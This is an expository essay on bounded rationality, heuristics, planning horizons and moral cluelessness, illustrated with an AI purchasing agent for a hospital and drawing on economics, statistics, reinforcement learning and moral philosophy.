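Like a central planner, an AI agent can't foresee all the effects of its actions, but concluding that it should obey rules instead of calculating requires several premises that the case against central planning doesn't supply.

The argument depends on treating the agent as a planner. But the hospital's buyer may be closer to Hayek's "man on the spot", who knows local conditions and responds to prices. Hayek's general rules restrict how such people may treat others but leave them free to pursue their own aims as cleverly as they can. An agent that minimizes the hospital's costs without committing fraud or breaking contracts would fit this scheme well.

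The rules also have to contain knowledge that the agent lacks. Contract law draws on centuries of disputes, while a rule that a developer wrote for AI buyers last month draws only on the developer's foresight and any tests the company has run. Hayek distinguishes general rules of conduct, which apply to everyone whatever their aims, from an organization's rules, which help its members carry out assigned tasks. "Keep ten days' stock of emergency drugs" is an organization's rule. The hospital has to justify it by its results, because the rule has not been through a long history of selection.

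Even a rule that has worked well for people may not suit AI agents. One hospital can order a little extra at the first rumor of a shortage without doing harm. But if the same AI model buys for a thousand hospitals and orders extra for all of them within a minute, it could cause the shortage.

Finally, the agent's own judgment has to be worse than the rule when the two conflict. Suppose a rule forbids switching suppliers, and breaking it saves $10,000 if the agent is right about the new supplier but costs $500,000 if it is wrong. Breaking the rule makes money on average only if the agent is right more than 98 percent of the time. At least by this measure, an agent that is right 90 percent of the time should follow the rule, and one that is right 99 percent of the time should break it. Hayek's argument doesn't establish how reliable a particular agent is.

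The argument does help the hospital decide where to leave decisions and how to obtain information. The hospital could give each ward a budget and let the nurses choose their gloves. It could also make suppliers pay $300,000 for a failed delivery. A supplier that privately estimates a 10 percent chance of failure would have to add $30,000 to its bid to cover the risk, while one that estimates a 1 percent chance would add only $3,000. The hospital could then learn something from the bids about the filling machine that the plant's manager won't discuss.

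This works only if suppliers can pay the penalty, since a company near bankruptcy may bid low and hope to avoid it. A price also reflects only the costs that somebody in the market has to bear. If the hospital's deal makes a shortage slightly more likely for everyone else, no bid includes that harm.

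## When do simple heuristics and short lookahead beat full calculation?

A simple rule can do better than an agent's own calculations because calculating takes time and relies on estimates that may be wrong. Faster computers reduce the time, but they may not reduce the errors, because a more elaborate calculation often relies on more estimates.

### Counting the cost of thinking

Standard economic theory described a person who knows nearly everything relevant to a choice, has stable preferences and can calculate which option is best. The economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), questioned this "economic man" and proposed satisficing instead. A satisficer sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. (AI safety researchers later proposed satisficing for another purpose, to limit the damage a powerful agent can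 do.)

Suppose bids for a hospital contract are worth anything from $0 to $100,000, with every value equally likely, and each bid costs $2,000 in staff time to obtain. A buyer who accepts the first bid worth at least $80,000 needs five bids on average. The accepted bid is worth $90,000 on average, which leaves $80,000 after search costs. Holding out for $95,000 leaves only $57,500 because it takes 20 bids on average, while settling for $50,000 takes two and leaves $71,000. The best aspiration level is $80,000, but the buyer can't calculate that without knowing how the bids are distributed.

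In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good described a more general standard, type II rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". If an hour's delay costs the hospital $100, and successive hours of analysis would improve the contract by $400, $150 and $50, the buyer should stop after two hours. But the buyer has to estimate the value of the third hour before spending it, and making that estimate also takes time.

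### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), address this difficulty by asking which program a designer should install, rather than which action or series of calculations is best. A chess program that searches every line to the end would eventually find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. No program can play the best move every time under tournament rules, but among the programs a particular computer can run, at least one must have the best expected score.

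They call such a program bounded-optimal. In symbols, it is the program l that maximizes

V(l, M, E)

where M is the machine, E is the range of environments the agent might face, each with its probability, and V is the expected value of what happens when l runs on M. The maximum is over the programs that M can run, so a bounded-optimal agent never has to do anything its machine can't do. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. The best chess player is somewhere among them, though nobody knows which one it is.

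Russell and Subramanian work out some simpler cases, including a machine that must read the address on each letter and send it to a bin before the next letter arrives. Suppose, using figures from their paper, that the machine has three ways of choosing a bin. The quick one takes 2 seconds and earns 0.2 on average, the medium one takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. The slow method is best if letters always arrive 10 seconds apart, but the medium one is best if they always arrive 6 seconds apart.

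Now suppose the gap is equally likely to be any length up to ten seconds. The slow method finishes in time for 30 percent of letters and earns 0.21 on average, while the medium one finishes for half of them and earns 0.25. On a machine twice as fast, the slow method earns 0.455 and the medium one 0.375, so the ranking reverses.

Bounded optimality does not by itself favor simple methods, because on a fast machine the best program may search deeply, as AlphaZero does. The designer must also find that program, which may be as hard as solving the original planning problem. Even finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard.

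### Why ignoring information can help

Suppose a hospital with unlimited computation has taken ten deliveries from each of many new suppliers and wants to estimate how often each will be late. The true rates average 10 percent, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The hospital could use each supplier's own record or assume 10 percent for all of them.

Statisticians divide the expected error of such an estimate into two parts:

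expected squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the estimate over many fresh samples. Variance measures how much the estimate changes from one sample to the next. A supplier's own record has no bias, but with ten deliveries its variance is about 0.0088. The flat 10 percent estimate has no variance, and its squared bias averages 0.0025. Ignoring the individual records therefore cuts the expected squared error by more than two-thirds. The records become more accurate than the flat estimate only after about 35 deliveries from each supplier.

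A weighted average of a supplier's own record and the general average does better than either alone. If the buyer gives the record a weight of 22 percent and the general average 78 percent, the expected squared error falls to about 0.0019. An agent that knew how much suppliers differ could give each record the right weight, so the extra information would not hurt it. The danger comes from estimating too many things from too little data, which statisticians call overfitting.

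The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that simple heuristics succeed for this reason. *Risk, uncertainty, and heuristics* (Mousavi and Gigerenzer, 2014) argues that heuristics can reduce estimation error, so they are more than shortcuts that give up accuracy to save effort. It describes an experiment in which students were asked whether Detroit or Milwaukee was larger. German students answered correctly 90 percent of the time and American students 60 percent. Most of the Germans had never heard of Milwaukee, so they picked the city they recognized, while the Americans knew both names and could not use that method.

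The method works because larger cities tend to be better known, and it would be useless for deciding which of two cities is colder. Mousavi and Gigerenzer (2017), in *Heuristics are Tools for Uncertainty*, accept that heuristics are good or bad only in relation to an environment. That makes it hard to test the general claim that heuristics work well under uncertainty. A fairer test would compare a particular heuristic with serious competitors on data that was not used to fit any of them.

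### Fourteen models against equal shares

Investment research provides such a test. In 1952 Harry Markowitz showed how to divide money among assets to get the best balance of return and risk. His method requires estimates of each asset's expected return, how much that return varies, and how closely it moves with the return of every other asset. That means 350 estimates for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. The 1/N rule requires no estimates and puts an equal share of the money in each asset.

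DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested the calculated portfolios on returns that came after the data used to calculate them. They tried 14 models, many with corrections for estimation error, on seven sets of monthly returns. As they report in a 2006 draft, *1/N*, no model was consistently better than equal shares. They measured each strategy's Sharpe ratio (the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of returns), the risk-free return that an investor would consider equally good, and the amount of trading required.

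The draft shows how a small error can ruin the calculation. Two assets both have an expected return of 8 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percent, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99, so they move almost exactly together. The best division is half and half. If the investor mistakenly estimates the first asset's return at 9 percent, the formula recommends putting 635 percent of the investor's money in it, and borrowing and selling 535 percent's worth of the second asset to fund the purchase.

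With enough data, the basic optimizing model would eventually beat equal shares. Using figures typical of the American stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that it would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Investors typically use five or ten years of data.

Yuan and Zhou (2023), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, explain these figures with a formula. If S is the best Sharpe ratio that anyone could achieve with N assets, an optimizer that estimates everything from T months of data achieves roughly the fraction

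√[(1 − N/T) / (1 + N/(T·S²))]

of it when N is large. They take S to be 0.144 a month, close to the figure for large American companies, and suppose that equal shares achieve 85 percent of it. The optimizer then needs 3,205 months of data to catch up with 25 assets. With the ten years of data that investors commonly use, the formula gives it only about 27 percent of the best possible ratio.

Equal shares do not always beat an optimized portfolio. DeMiguel and colleagues offer the rule as a benchmark, not a recommended strategy. Their simulations favored optimization when there was a lot of data and few assets, and when the best portfolio was much better than an equal one. Yuan and Zhou prove that equal shares approach the optimum as the number of assets grows, if all returns share a single common factor and the remaining risks cancel out. They also find that mixing equal shares with an optimized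 portfolio beats equal shares alone when there are few assets relative to the amount of data.

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison with returns up to 2023. More strategies beat equal shares on some datasets than before, but none did so on all. With ten years of data, the basic optimizer had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 on 24 American portfolios, compared with 0.19 for equal shares, but on 11 industry portfolios it had 0.06, compared with 0.22 for equal shares.

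The assets in these studies were mostly broad portfolios chosen in advance, so dividing money equally among them could not go badly wrong. A hospital that split its saline orders equally among five sound suppliers might do well for the same reason. If one of the five were close to bankruptcy, the hospital would do better to use that information.

### How far ahead should an agent look?

Looking a shorter distance ahead is another way of ignoring information. If an agent counts only the first H steps, and no step can bring a reward larger than R, the discounted value it leaves out is at most

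γᴴ · R / (1 − γ)

Rewards after step H can be worth up to γᴴ of the most the agent could ever collect, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, that is about 37 percent for 100 steps and under 1 percent for 500. Even an agent with a perfect model could therefore lose a lot by planning only 100 steps ahead, though it often won't. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) identifies features of the rewards and of how states change that keep the loss small. For instance, if this week's glove order makes no difference to a stockroom after a month, looking further than a month ahead can't improve the order.

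Agents seldom have a perfect model. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied an agent that estimates its model from data, plans with one discount factor and gets its score with another, higher one. A shorter horizon can then raise the score even when computation costs nothing. With h for the planner's rough horizon, 1/(1−γ), and h* for the true one, their limit on the planner's loss is

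loss ≤ R(h* − h) + 2Rh² · √[ln(2·S·A·Π/δ) / 2n]

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, n is how many times the agent has observed each action in each state, and δ is the probability that the limit fails. Π is the number of policies that could be best at that horizon under some set of transition probabilities. The first term is the loss from ignoring the future, which falls steadily as the planner looks further ahead. The second is the loss from planning with a faulty model, which grows at least as fast as the square of the horizon.

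Π links the planning horizon to overfitting. An agent that cares only about the immediate reward has one candidate policy, barring ties, because it ignores where its actions lead. As the horizon lengthens, more policies become candidates, so a small sample is more likely to make a bad one look best. In a world with ten states and two actions, the number of candidates rises from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

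The formula is too loose to set a horizon in practice. In a world that small, an agent using it would need thousands of observations of every action in every state before looking even ten steps ahead. The experiments are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds of that size, with a true γ of 0.99. In each, an agent collected 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions, built a model by counting what happened, and computed the best policy for that model at various values of γ. They then measured how well each policy did in the world the data came from, repeating the process with 1,000 datasets for each amount of data.

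The best γ for planning rose with the amount of data but stayed far below the true γ. Even with 50 runs it averaged less than 0.65, which gives a rough horizon of under three steps, compared with a true horizon of 100. But short horizons suit these worlds. Each action leads to one of five states picked at random, so its effects probably fade within a few steps. The same planner would do badly in a world where one early choice determines everything that follows.

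The same pattern appeared in a larger problem, in which a simulated rover searches for valuable rocks. The agent had an accurate simulator but could run it only a limited number of times. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 runs per decision, an intermediate search depth always scored best, and the best depth increased with the number of runs. Searching too many steps ahead leaves too few runs to judge each possibility.

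An agent can choose its planning horizon by testing candidates on held-out data. Jiang and colleagues split the data into three parts, planned on two of them at each candidate γ, and scored the resulting policy on a model built from the third, using the true γ. Averaged over the three possible splits, this did almost as well as the best fixed choice for each amount of data. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) lets the horizon vary from state to state, so that the agent looks further ahead where its model has proved more accurate. In the paper's experiments, agents with this variable horizon learned more efficiently. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, find that shorter horizons may help especially when part of the state is hidden, as it is for the hospital's buyer.

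A test of this kind can't reveal consequences that are missing from the data. If a buyer has only two years of records, for example, the test can't reveal a shortage that occurs four years after a contract.

### Improving plans one piece at a time

The philosopher John Pollock raises a different objection to full calculation in *Against Optimality*. He argues that outside small, closed problems, there may be no best plan to find. For example, an office robot might be able to deliver a document to office 1, worth 10 points, or to office 2, worth 8. Office 1 looks better, but delivering to office 2 and then recharging the battery is worth 13, and delivering to office 1 and then recharging is worth 15. Since the robot can keep adding steps toward new goals, almost every plan has a rival with a higher expected value, and a robot that adopted only unbeaten plans would never adopt one.

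Pollock uses the example of a truck that has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver to answer the objection that recharging the battery is a separate matter. The truck can carry both at once and risk its springs, or make two trips. The best choice is to combine the plan for the gold with the plan for the silver, so a theory that did not allow combining plans for separate goals would get this case wrong.

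Plans that cover everything the agent will ever do can't grow in this way, and expected value can rank them. But no agent could write down such a plan, because it would have to cover far too many situations, as in the storeroom of 1,000 items.

Pollock proposes that an agent should instead keep a master plan, the combination of all the plans it has adopted and not yet carried out. It should make a change C to its master plan M whenever

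EV(M after C) − EV(M) > 0

This differs from satisficing because the agent keeps searching after it finds a plan good enough to act on, and replaces that plan if it finds a better one in time.

Pollock's proposal still judges plans by expected value but doesn't search for the best one. Its weakness is that improving plans piecemeal can miss changes that help only when made together. For example, moving the hospital's saline and glove contracts to the same supplier might be worthwhile even though moving either one alone doesn't look worthwhile. Pollock allows changes to several plans at once, but 30 plans have about a billion possible combinations. He assumes that most plans hardly affect one another and that ordinary reasoning will reveal the exceptions. Where this is true, an agent can find good plans with little computation, but it has no guarantee of how close they are to the best.

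### Who chooses the heuristic?

All these methods face the same objection. An agent that satisfices must choose an aspiration level, and one that looks a few steps ahead must choose a horizon. Each choice is another decision problem, so the agent seems to need a method for choosing its method, then a method for choosing that one, and so on forever.

The first step of this regress can already be intractable. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), describe a newspaper that has a few hours before dawn to improve its delivery routes in three cities. With five hours of computing time, it should spend three on the first city and two on the second. With six, it should instead spend all six on the third. Dividing the time optimally is NP-complete even if the newspaper knows exactly what each hour would save. The problem becomes tractable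 if each extra hour spent on a city saves less than the one before, but this condition fails for the many algorithms that need a setup period before they save anything.

In another of their examples, a robot reaches a gap that may be a staircase, a hole or a canyon, and must choose which tests to run. If it has time for only one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, but if it has time for two, it should first drop an object and listen for the impact. Choosing tests optimally is PSPACE-hard in general, so deciding what to find out can be as hard as planning with hidden states.

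Even when an agent can tractably decide how long to plan, making that decision takes time away from planning. The agent then has to decide how to divide its time between the two, which *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) identifies as the start of an infinite regress. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) likewise concludes that reasoning about the resources used by reasoning is not an adequate model of a limited agent, because that reasoning also uses resources.

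The regress does not favor full calculation, because an agent that decides to calculate everything has also chosen a method, and it can't have calculated that choice first. An agent can also use a heuristic without having chosen it. Fielders catch a high ball by running so that it seems to approach in a straight line. Few of them could name this method, which evolution and practice selected by trial and error. Training selects heuristics for AI agents in the same way. AlphaZero's network, for example, learned before the match which moves deserve attention.

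Cognitive scientists have developed this reply into an approach called resource-rational analysis. They work out which strategy would make the best use of a mind's limited time and memory in a given environment, then check whether people behave as if they used it. People don't have to work out the best strategy themselves to use it. An engineer can similarly do the optimizing in advance, so that an agent only has to apply the result. If a hospital group uses 1,000 hours of computing time to test purchasing rules and then applies the best one to a million orders, the testing averages 3.6 seconds per order.

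That stops the regress but doesn't solve the problem Conitzer and Sandholm describe. They regard their results as proof that ideal reasoning about reasoning is sometimes infeasible, not as an argument against attempting it. Testing finds only the best rule among those tested, and only for conditions like those of the test. If a major supplier closes, the hospital may have to choose a rule again with very little evidence.

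### Where each method wins

The evidence supports some working conditions, which concern how well an agent does its job and not how safely it fails.

| Method | Tends to win when | Tends to lose when |
|---|---|---|
| Full calculation | The options and probabilities are known, the problem is small or well structured, and data are plentiful for the number of estimates | Small errors in the estimates produce large changes in the plan |
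| Simple heuristic | Data are scarce, there is a lot to estimate, and the rule has worked in similar conditions | Conditions change, or the ignored information would have revealed a large difference between options |
| Short lookahead | Effects fade quickly, or the model is unreliable beyond a few steps | An early choice has large delayed effects |
| Satisficing | Each further option costs a lot to examine and good ones are common | The aspiration level is badly wrong, or a much better option is worth a long search |
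| Piecemeal improvement | Plans rarely interfere with one another | Improvement requires many changes at once |

High stakes are a reason to put more effort into a decision, but they don't always favor a more elaborate method. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* illustrates the first point by noting that it is sensible to buy a satisfactory apple in a few seconds, but not obviously sensible to buy an orchard that way. If estimation error is the problem, though, the same simple rule may be best for both purchases, and the orchard buyer should put the extra effort into getting better information.

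A hospital may need several of these methods. It has thousands of past glove orders, so it can optimize those purchases. It may have seen only two or three serious saline shortages, so an elaborate model of them would mostly fit noise, and a fixed reserve could do better. Deciding whether to build its own saline plant is harder, because a short planning horizon would automatically rule out the plant and a long one would depend on guesses about the market ten years from now. An AI buyer that pooled records from thousands of hospitals could optimize more of these decisions, but it would still have no data on a kind of shortage that has never happened.

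## Is it right to ignore consequences that nobody can estimate?

A hospital buyer ordering gloves doesn't consider how the order might affect people born in 200 years, and could hardly do so, since nobody knows whether those effects are good or bad. But those people can suffer as much as today's patients, so it isn't obviously right to leave them out. This problem is most serious for consequentialism, which holds that the right act is the one with the best consequences. It also affects most other moral theories, because they give consequences some weight.

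### Lenman's argument

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that consequentialism leaves us with almost no idea which acts are right. The argument starts from how easily an act changes who will exist. In an example from Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016), someone stops to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people's journeys by a few seconds, their delays affect more people, and before long a couple conceives a child slightly later than they would have. A different sperm fertilizes the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child and its descendants do is partly a consequence of helping the old lady.

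MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* sets out the argument in steps, which in shortened form are:

1. Acts that change who will exist, or that lead to such acts, have massive effects that nobody can foresee.
2. Many of the most important acts are of this kind, and so are a great many trivial ones.
3. So the foreseeable consequences of these acts are a drop in the ocean of their actual consequences.
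4. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
5. So if consequentialism is true, we can hardly ever tell whether such an act is right.
6. Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust was such an act, and we can tell that it was wrong. So consequentialism is false.

Greaves argues that the number of people whose existence depends on an act grows with each generation, so distant effects do not fade away as some philosophers have hoped. Random effects also seldom cancel completely, contrary to the hope that the good and bad ones would offset each other. If 10,000 independent effects each add or subtract one unit of value at random, the total is on average about 80 units from zero. With a million effects, the average distance is about 800. Greaves concludes that the act with the better foreseeable effects has the better total consequences only about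 half the time.

### When unknown effects cancel in expectation

Greaves's answer to Lenman is to compare expected consequences instead of actual ones. Suppose helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. Let v be the value of that outcome (a large negative number), p its probability if the person helps, and q its probability if the person walks on. The possibility then adds

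(p − q) · v

to the difference in expected value between helping and walking on. For every story in which helping produces the dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which walking on does. So p equals q, and the possibility adds nothing, however large v is. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless, because the foreseeable effects decide which act has the higher expected value.

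Lenman had anticipated this reply and objected that it relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no evidence favoring any of them. The principle can contradict itself. For example, the probability that a book of unknown color is red is 1/2 if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/4 if they are red, blue, green and yellow.

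Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle of indifference is false but thinks some restricted version must be true. Without one, a patient would have no grounds for believing a medical trial, since interpreting the results requires some assumption about how likely each result was beforehand. The stories about the dictator match each other exactly, so they seem a clear case for equal probabilities. In *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), Mason concedes that nobody can defend the principle independently, but argues that giving it up would mean giving up practical rationality altogether.

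*Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an Effective Altruism Forum reply to Lenman's paper of the same name, disputes the image of a drop in the ocean. It argues that saving a life is just as important when larger things are also at stake. The essay also denies that ignorance could refute consequentialism. Suppose the gods give someone a box and say that opening it will either cause a future holocaust or prevent one. The person has no way to choose well, but which outcome follows still matters enormously.

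### When they do not cancel

Other unknown effects don't come in matching pairs. Greaves's main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bed nets. The nets save children's lives, which probably changes the size of the population. The population may grow because more children survive, or parents may have fewer children because they expect them to live. A larger population might produce more inventions or do more damage to the environment. The serious arguments on each side are too different in kind to cancel by symmetry.

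Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where there are reasons to think that one act's unforeseeable effects will tend to be substantially better, reasons to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them. The buyer's choice of the cheapest saline may be an example. Low prices leave more money for treating patients, but they may also drive manufacturers out of the market, and both effects could continue for decades.

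*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. Greaves herself notes that decisions about which job to take or whether to give up caffeine meet the conditions for complex cases, yet most people make them without feeling paralyzed. Donors who feel paralyzed are therefore either overreacting or uncomfortable for some other reason.

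Another response is to act on a best estimate. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, treats the problem as one of fragile probabilities, roughly those that a little more thought or evidence could change a lot. An agent can still calculate with a fragile probability, but if the stakes are astronomical, a tiny and arbitrary change in the estimate can reverse the decision.

### Mogensen's two charities

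Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, asks what follows if the evidence doesn't justify any single estimate. He represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions, each of which assigns a probability to every possibility. If the evidence shows only that the chance of a shortage is between 10 and 40 percent, the set includes functions with values throughout that range. Each function gives an act a different expected value, so "maximize expected value" no longer identifies one best act. Mogensen considers replacing it with the maximality rule, under which an agent prefers act A to act B only if

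EVₚ(A) > EVₚ(B) for every probability function p in the set

An act is permissible unless some alternative beats it on every function.

Mogensen applies the rule to a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation and Make-A-Wish, which arranges treats for critically ill children. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the malaria charity saved a young child's life for about $4,500, while Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 on an average wish. The malaria charity does far more good if only foreseeable effects count.

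But a donation might also change the risk of human extinction very slightly, through its effects on population, technology and the environment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that reducing this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, which implies that at least 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake. If so, a donation that saves one child does more harm than good if it also raises the probability of extinction by more than one in 10¹⁶. Mogensen thinks the evidence can't rule this out, so at least one function in the set should favor Make-A-Wish. In that case, neither charity beats the other on every function, and someone who wants only to do the most good may give to either.

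Mogensen acknowledges that the maximality rule has drawbacks, such as permitting some acts that no function ranks best. Suppose one function gives three acts expected values of 10, 0 and 4, and another gives them 0, 10 and 4. The third act is permissible because neither of the others beats it on both functions. A stricter rule permits only acts that are best on at least one function. It might forbid giving to Make-A-Wish once there are more charities to choose from, because a donor worried about overpopulation could do more good by funding family planning.

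The maximality rule can also let an agent turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose the probability of rain is anywhere from 10 to 90 percent. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both earns $5 whatever the weather. But each bet has a negative expected value for some probabilities in that range, so the rule permits an agent who considers them one at a time to refuse both.

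Mogensen claims only that nobody can show the rule is wrong. He can't prove that a rational person's probabilities must be so spread out, and he is inclined to believe that the malaria charity is the better choice. But he knows of no decision theory that supports this belief while giving weight to the far future and accounting for how little we know about it. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* suggests that a set of probability functions might contain useful information even when they don't all favor the same option. For example, it might matter that nearly all of them favor one charity. But this requires weighting the functions, and the reason for using a set was that no weighting seemed justified.

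### Right acts and good ways of deciding

Consequentialists have a different way to defend a buyer who ignores the distant future. They distinguish a criterion of rightness, the standard that makes an act right even if nobody can apply it, from a decision procedure, the method an agent uses to choose. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill pointed out that sailors rely on astronomy without doing the calculations at sea, because they carry an almanac. In 1971 R. Eugene Bales argued that a theory can correctly describe what makes acts right without giving anyone a usable way to identify them.

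R. M. Hare developed this into a two-level theory. At the critical level, people work out which principles have the best results, and at the intuitive level they apply those principles without recalculating. Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited powers of thought, who would need only the critical level, and a "prole" incapable of critical thought, who would need only the intuitive one. Real people fall in between. Peter Railton added in 1984 that a person may do more good by acting from love or loyalty than by constantly calculating the best outcome.

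A consequentialist can therefore tell the hospital's buyer to keep ten days' stock of emergency drugs rather than recalculate every morning. Some orders that follow this rule will have worse consequences than the alternatives. Those orders are wrong by the consequentialist criterion, but that doesn't mean the buyer should have used another procedure.

The distinction explains why an agent without enough time or computing power may use rules, but it doesn't solve the problem of cluelessness. Lenman suggests, according to the MIT handout, that a consequentialist has to choose a decision procedure by its results, and the long-run results of adopting a procedure are as hard to foresee as those of an act. The handout offers two replies. First, we may be largely but not completely clueless, and even a little knowledge could favor one procedure over another. Second, consequentialists could make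 expected value the criterion itself, so that it no longer has to be justified by actual results. The second reply works only if acts have definite expected values, which Mogensen's argument calls into question.

### When to break a rule

Rule consequentialism goes further and makes rules part of the criterion. It judges an act right if it follows from rules that would have the best results if everyone adopted them. W. D. Ross gave an example in 1930 that shows its appeal. Keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it to help somebody else would produce 1,001. Ross thought so small a gain could not justify breaking the promise. A rule consequentialist can agree, because people benefit from being able to rely on promises.

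J. J. C. Smart objected that this view tells people to keep a rule even when they know that breaking it would do more good, which he called "rule worship". If the rule exists to do good, it is hard to see why anyone should obey it in such a case. Adding an exception for every such case leads to a different problem, known as collapse. The rules become so detailed that following them is no different from judging each act separately.

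In *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents*, Agrawal and Danks try to avoid both problems. Their agent follows maxims, which are principles that approximate the criterion in many situations, but it can override them. In each case, the agent first decides whether an exception is worth considering. If so, it investigates and then does whatever looks best.

Suppose following the maxim has a value of 0. Overriding it is equally likely to gain or lose 2N, and an investigation would reveal which. After investigating, the agent overrides the maxim if that would bring a gain and follows it otherwise. The value of investigating is therefore

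½ · 2N + ½ · 0 = N

The agent should investigate only if the value of investigating, N, is greater than the cost. For example, a hospital might have a maxim against switching suppliers mid-contract. If a switch might gain or lose $200, investigating is worth $100, so a buyer whose investigations cost $1,000 should keep the contract. If the switch might gain or lose $200,000, investigating is worth $100,000, so the buyer should investigate.

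Agrawal and Danks also apply the model to lying. A friend asks where his weapon is, and you would prefer him not to have it. You have much more reason to consider lying if he has become mentally ill and you believe he will hurt someone.

The model answers the charge of rule worship, because the agent never keeps a maxim after finding that breaking it is better. But it doesn't provide what Ross wanted from rules. An agent who already knows that breaking the promise produces 1,001 units instead of 1,000 has nothing left to investigate, so under the model the agent should break it. Maxims can protect promises only because deliberation takes effort or because the loss of trust counts among the consequences. The model avoids collapse because detailed maxims take effort to develop, so an agent will refine them only for common or important situations.

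Cluelessness creates more trouble for the model, which assumes that an investigation settles the matter. If the investigation gives the wrong answer with probability e, its value falls to

N · (1 − 2e)

At e = 0.4, only a fifth of the original value remains. At e = 0.5, the investigation is no better than tossing a coin and is worth nothing, even if N is enormous. An agent in that position should follow its maxim without investigating. But this doesn't show that the maxim is good, since the model takes it as given.

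Agrawal and Danks suggest how an agent might arrive at a cautious maxim. Russian roulette offers a 5/6 chance of a thrill worth 1 and a 1/6 chance of death, which they score at −10⁹. An agent that imagines ten outcomes in proportion to their probabilities has a 16 percent chance of never imagining death, in which case it decides to play. Agrawal and Danks recommend that the agent imagine an outcome more often the further its value is from the average, and correct for this afterward. Under their formula, death makes up half of the imagined outcomes, so the chance that it is missing from all ten is only about one in a thousand. A strong aversion to a whole class of acts can therefore be reasonable for an agent with little time to think, even if most of the acts are harmless.

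### From what to do to how to decide

Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, start from the view that long-run effects account for most of the expected value of most options. Even getting up early might slightly change the distant future by making someone more productive. Thorstad and Mogensen identify two problems with this view. The first, which they call decision paralysis, is that it is unclear how people should ever act if they don't know the expected values of their options. The second, demandingness, is that choosing when to get up would take years if people had to work out those values first.

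Several obvious solutions fail. Gathering more evidence takes more effort and is itself an act with unknown long-run effects. Ignoring very small probabilities doesn't help if nobody can tell whether the relevant probabilities fall below the cutoff. Another option is to use a set of probability functions and permit any act that is best on at least one of them. That rule permits far too much, because even skipping work to poison pigeons is probably best on one of the functions.

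Thorstad and Mogensen instead use Herbert Simon's distinction between substantive rationality, which concerns what to do, and procedural rationality, which concerns how to decide. A choice can be rational in one sense but not the other. An investor who buys the best available stock because mysterious voices recommended it has made a good choice in an irrational way. Conversely, if a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens a safe, it would be rational for the man to make himself temporarily irrational, because threats would then not work on him.

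Thorstad and Mogensen think it is often clear how to decide even when it is unclear what to do. Someone with a billion dollars to give away should build detailed models of how different projects would affect the long-run future. Someone with $500 should let a better-informed organization choose or, failing that, make a quick comparison. Someone deciding whether to get out of bed should think briefly, and only about the morning ahead. They list seven features of a decision that explain these differences.

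| Feature | Ignoring long-run effects is more reasonable when |
|---|---|
| Decision costs | Estimating the effects would take a lot of time, money or effort |
| Predictability | More effort would hardly improve the forecast |
| Stakes | Little depends on choosing well |
| Number of variables | A long-run model would need many more inputs |
| Auxiliary assumptions | The model would need assumptions that the data don't settle |
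| Estimation bias | The inputs are themselves estimates and are probably skewed |
| Testability | Nobody has observed the outcomes that the model predicts |

The first three features concern whether better decisions are worth the effort. The other four suggest that a more elaborate model would be less accurate, as it was for investors with too little data. All seven favor a simple rule for the buyer's daily glove order. A national health service choosing a purchasing policy for every hospital has much more at stake, so it has more reason to study the long-run effects on manufacturers. The last four features would still make its model unreliable, however.

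### Does short-run success count?

Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written a series of essays about decisions whose possible outcomes we can't list, doubts that this inability justifies relying on heuristics. People trust a heuristic because they have seen it work, but only over months or years, and he asks why that success should carry over to effects across thousands of years. He also objects that the statistical argument for simple models doesn't apply when the main danger is a possibility that every model has left out. He considers our intuitions about which procedures work over such long periods extremely unreliable.

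Thorstad and Mogensen acknowledge part of this, since their list includes testability. Nobody has observed the long-run effects of getting up early, so nobody can test a model of them. They could reply that elaborate models have no long-run record either, and that when neither method has proved better, it makes sense to use the one that takes less computation.

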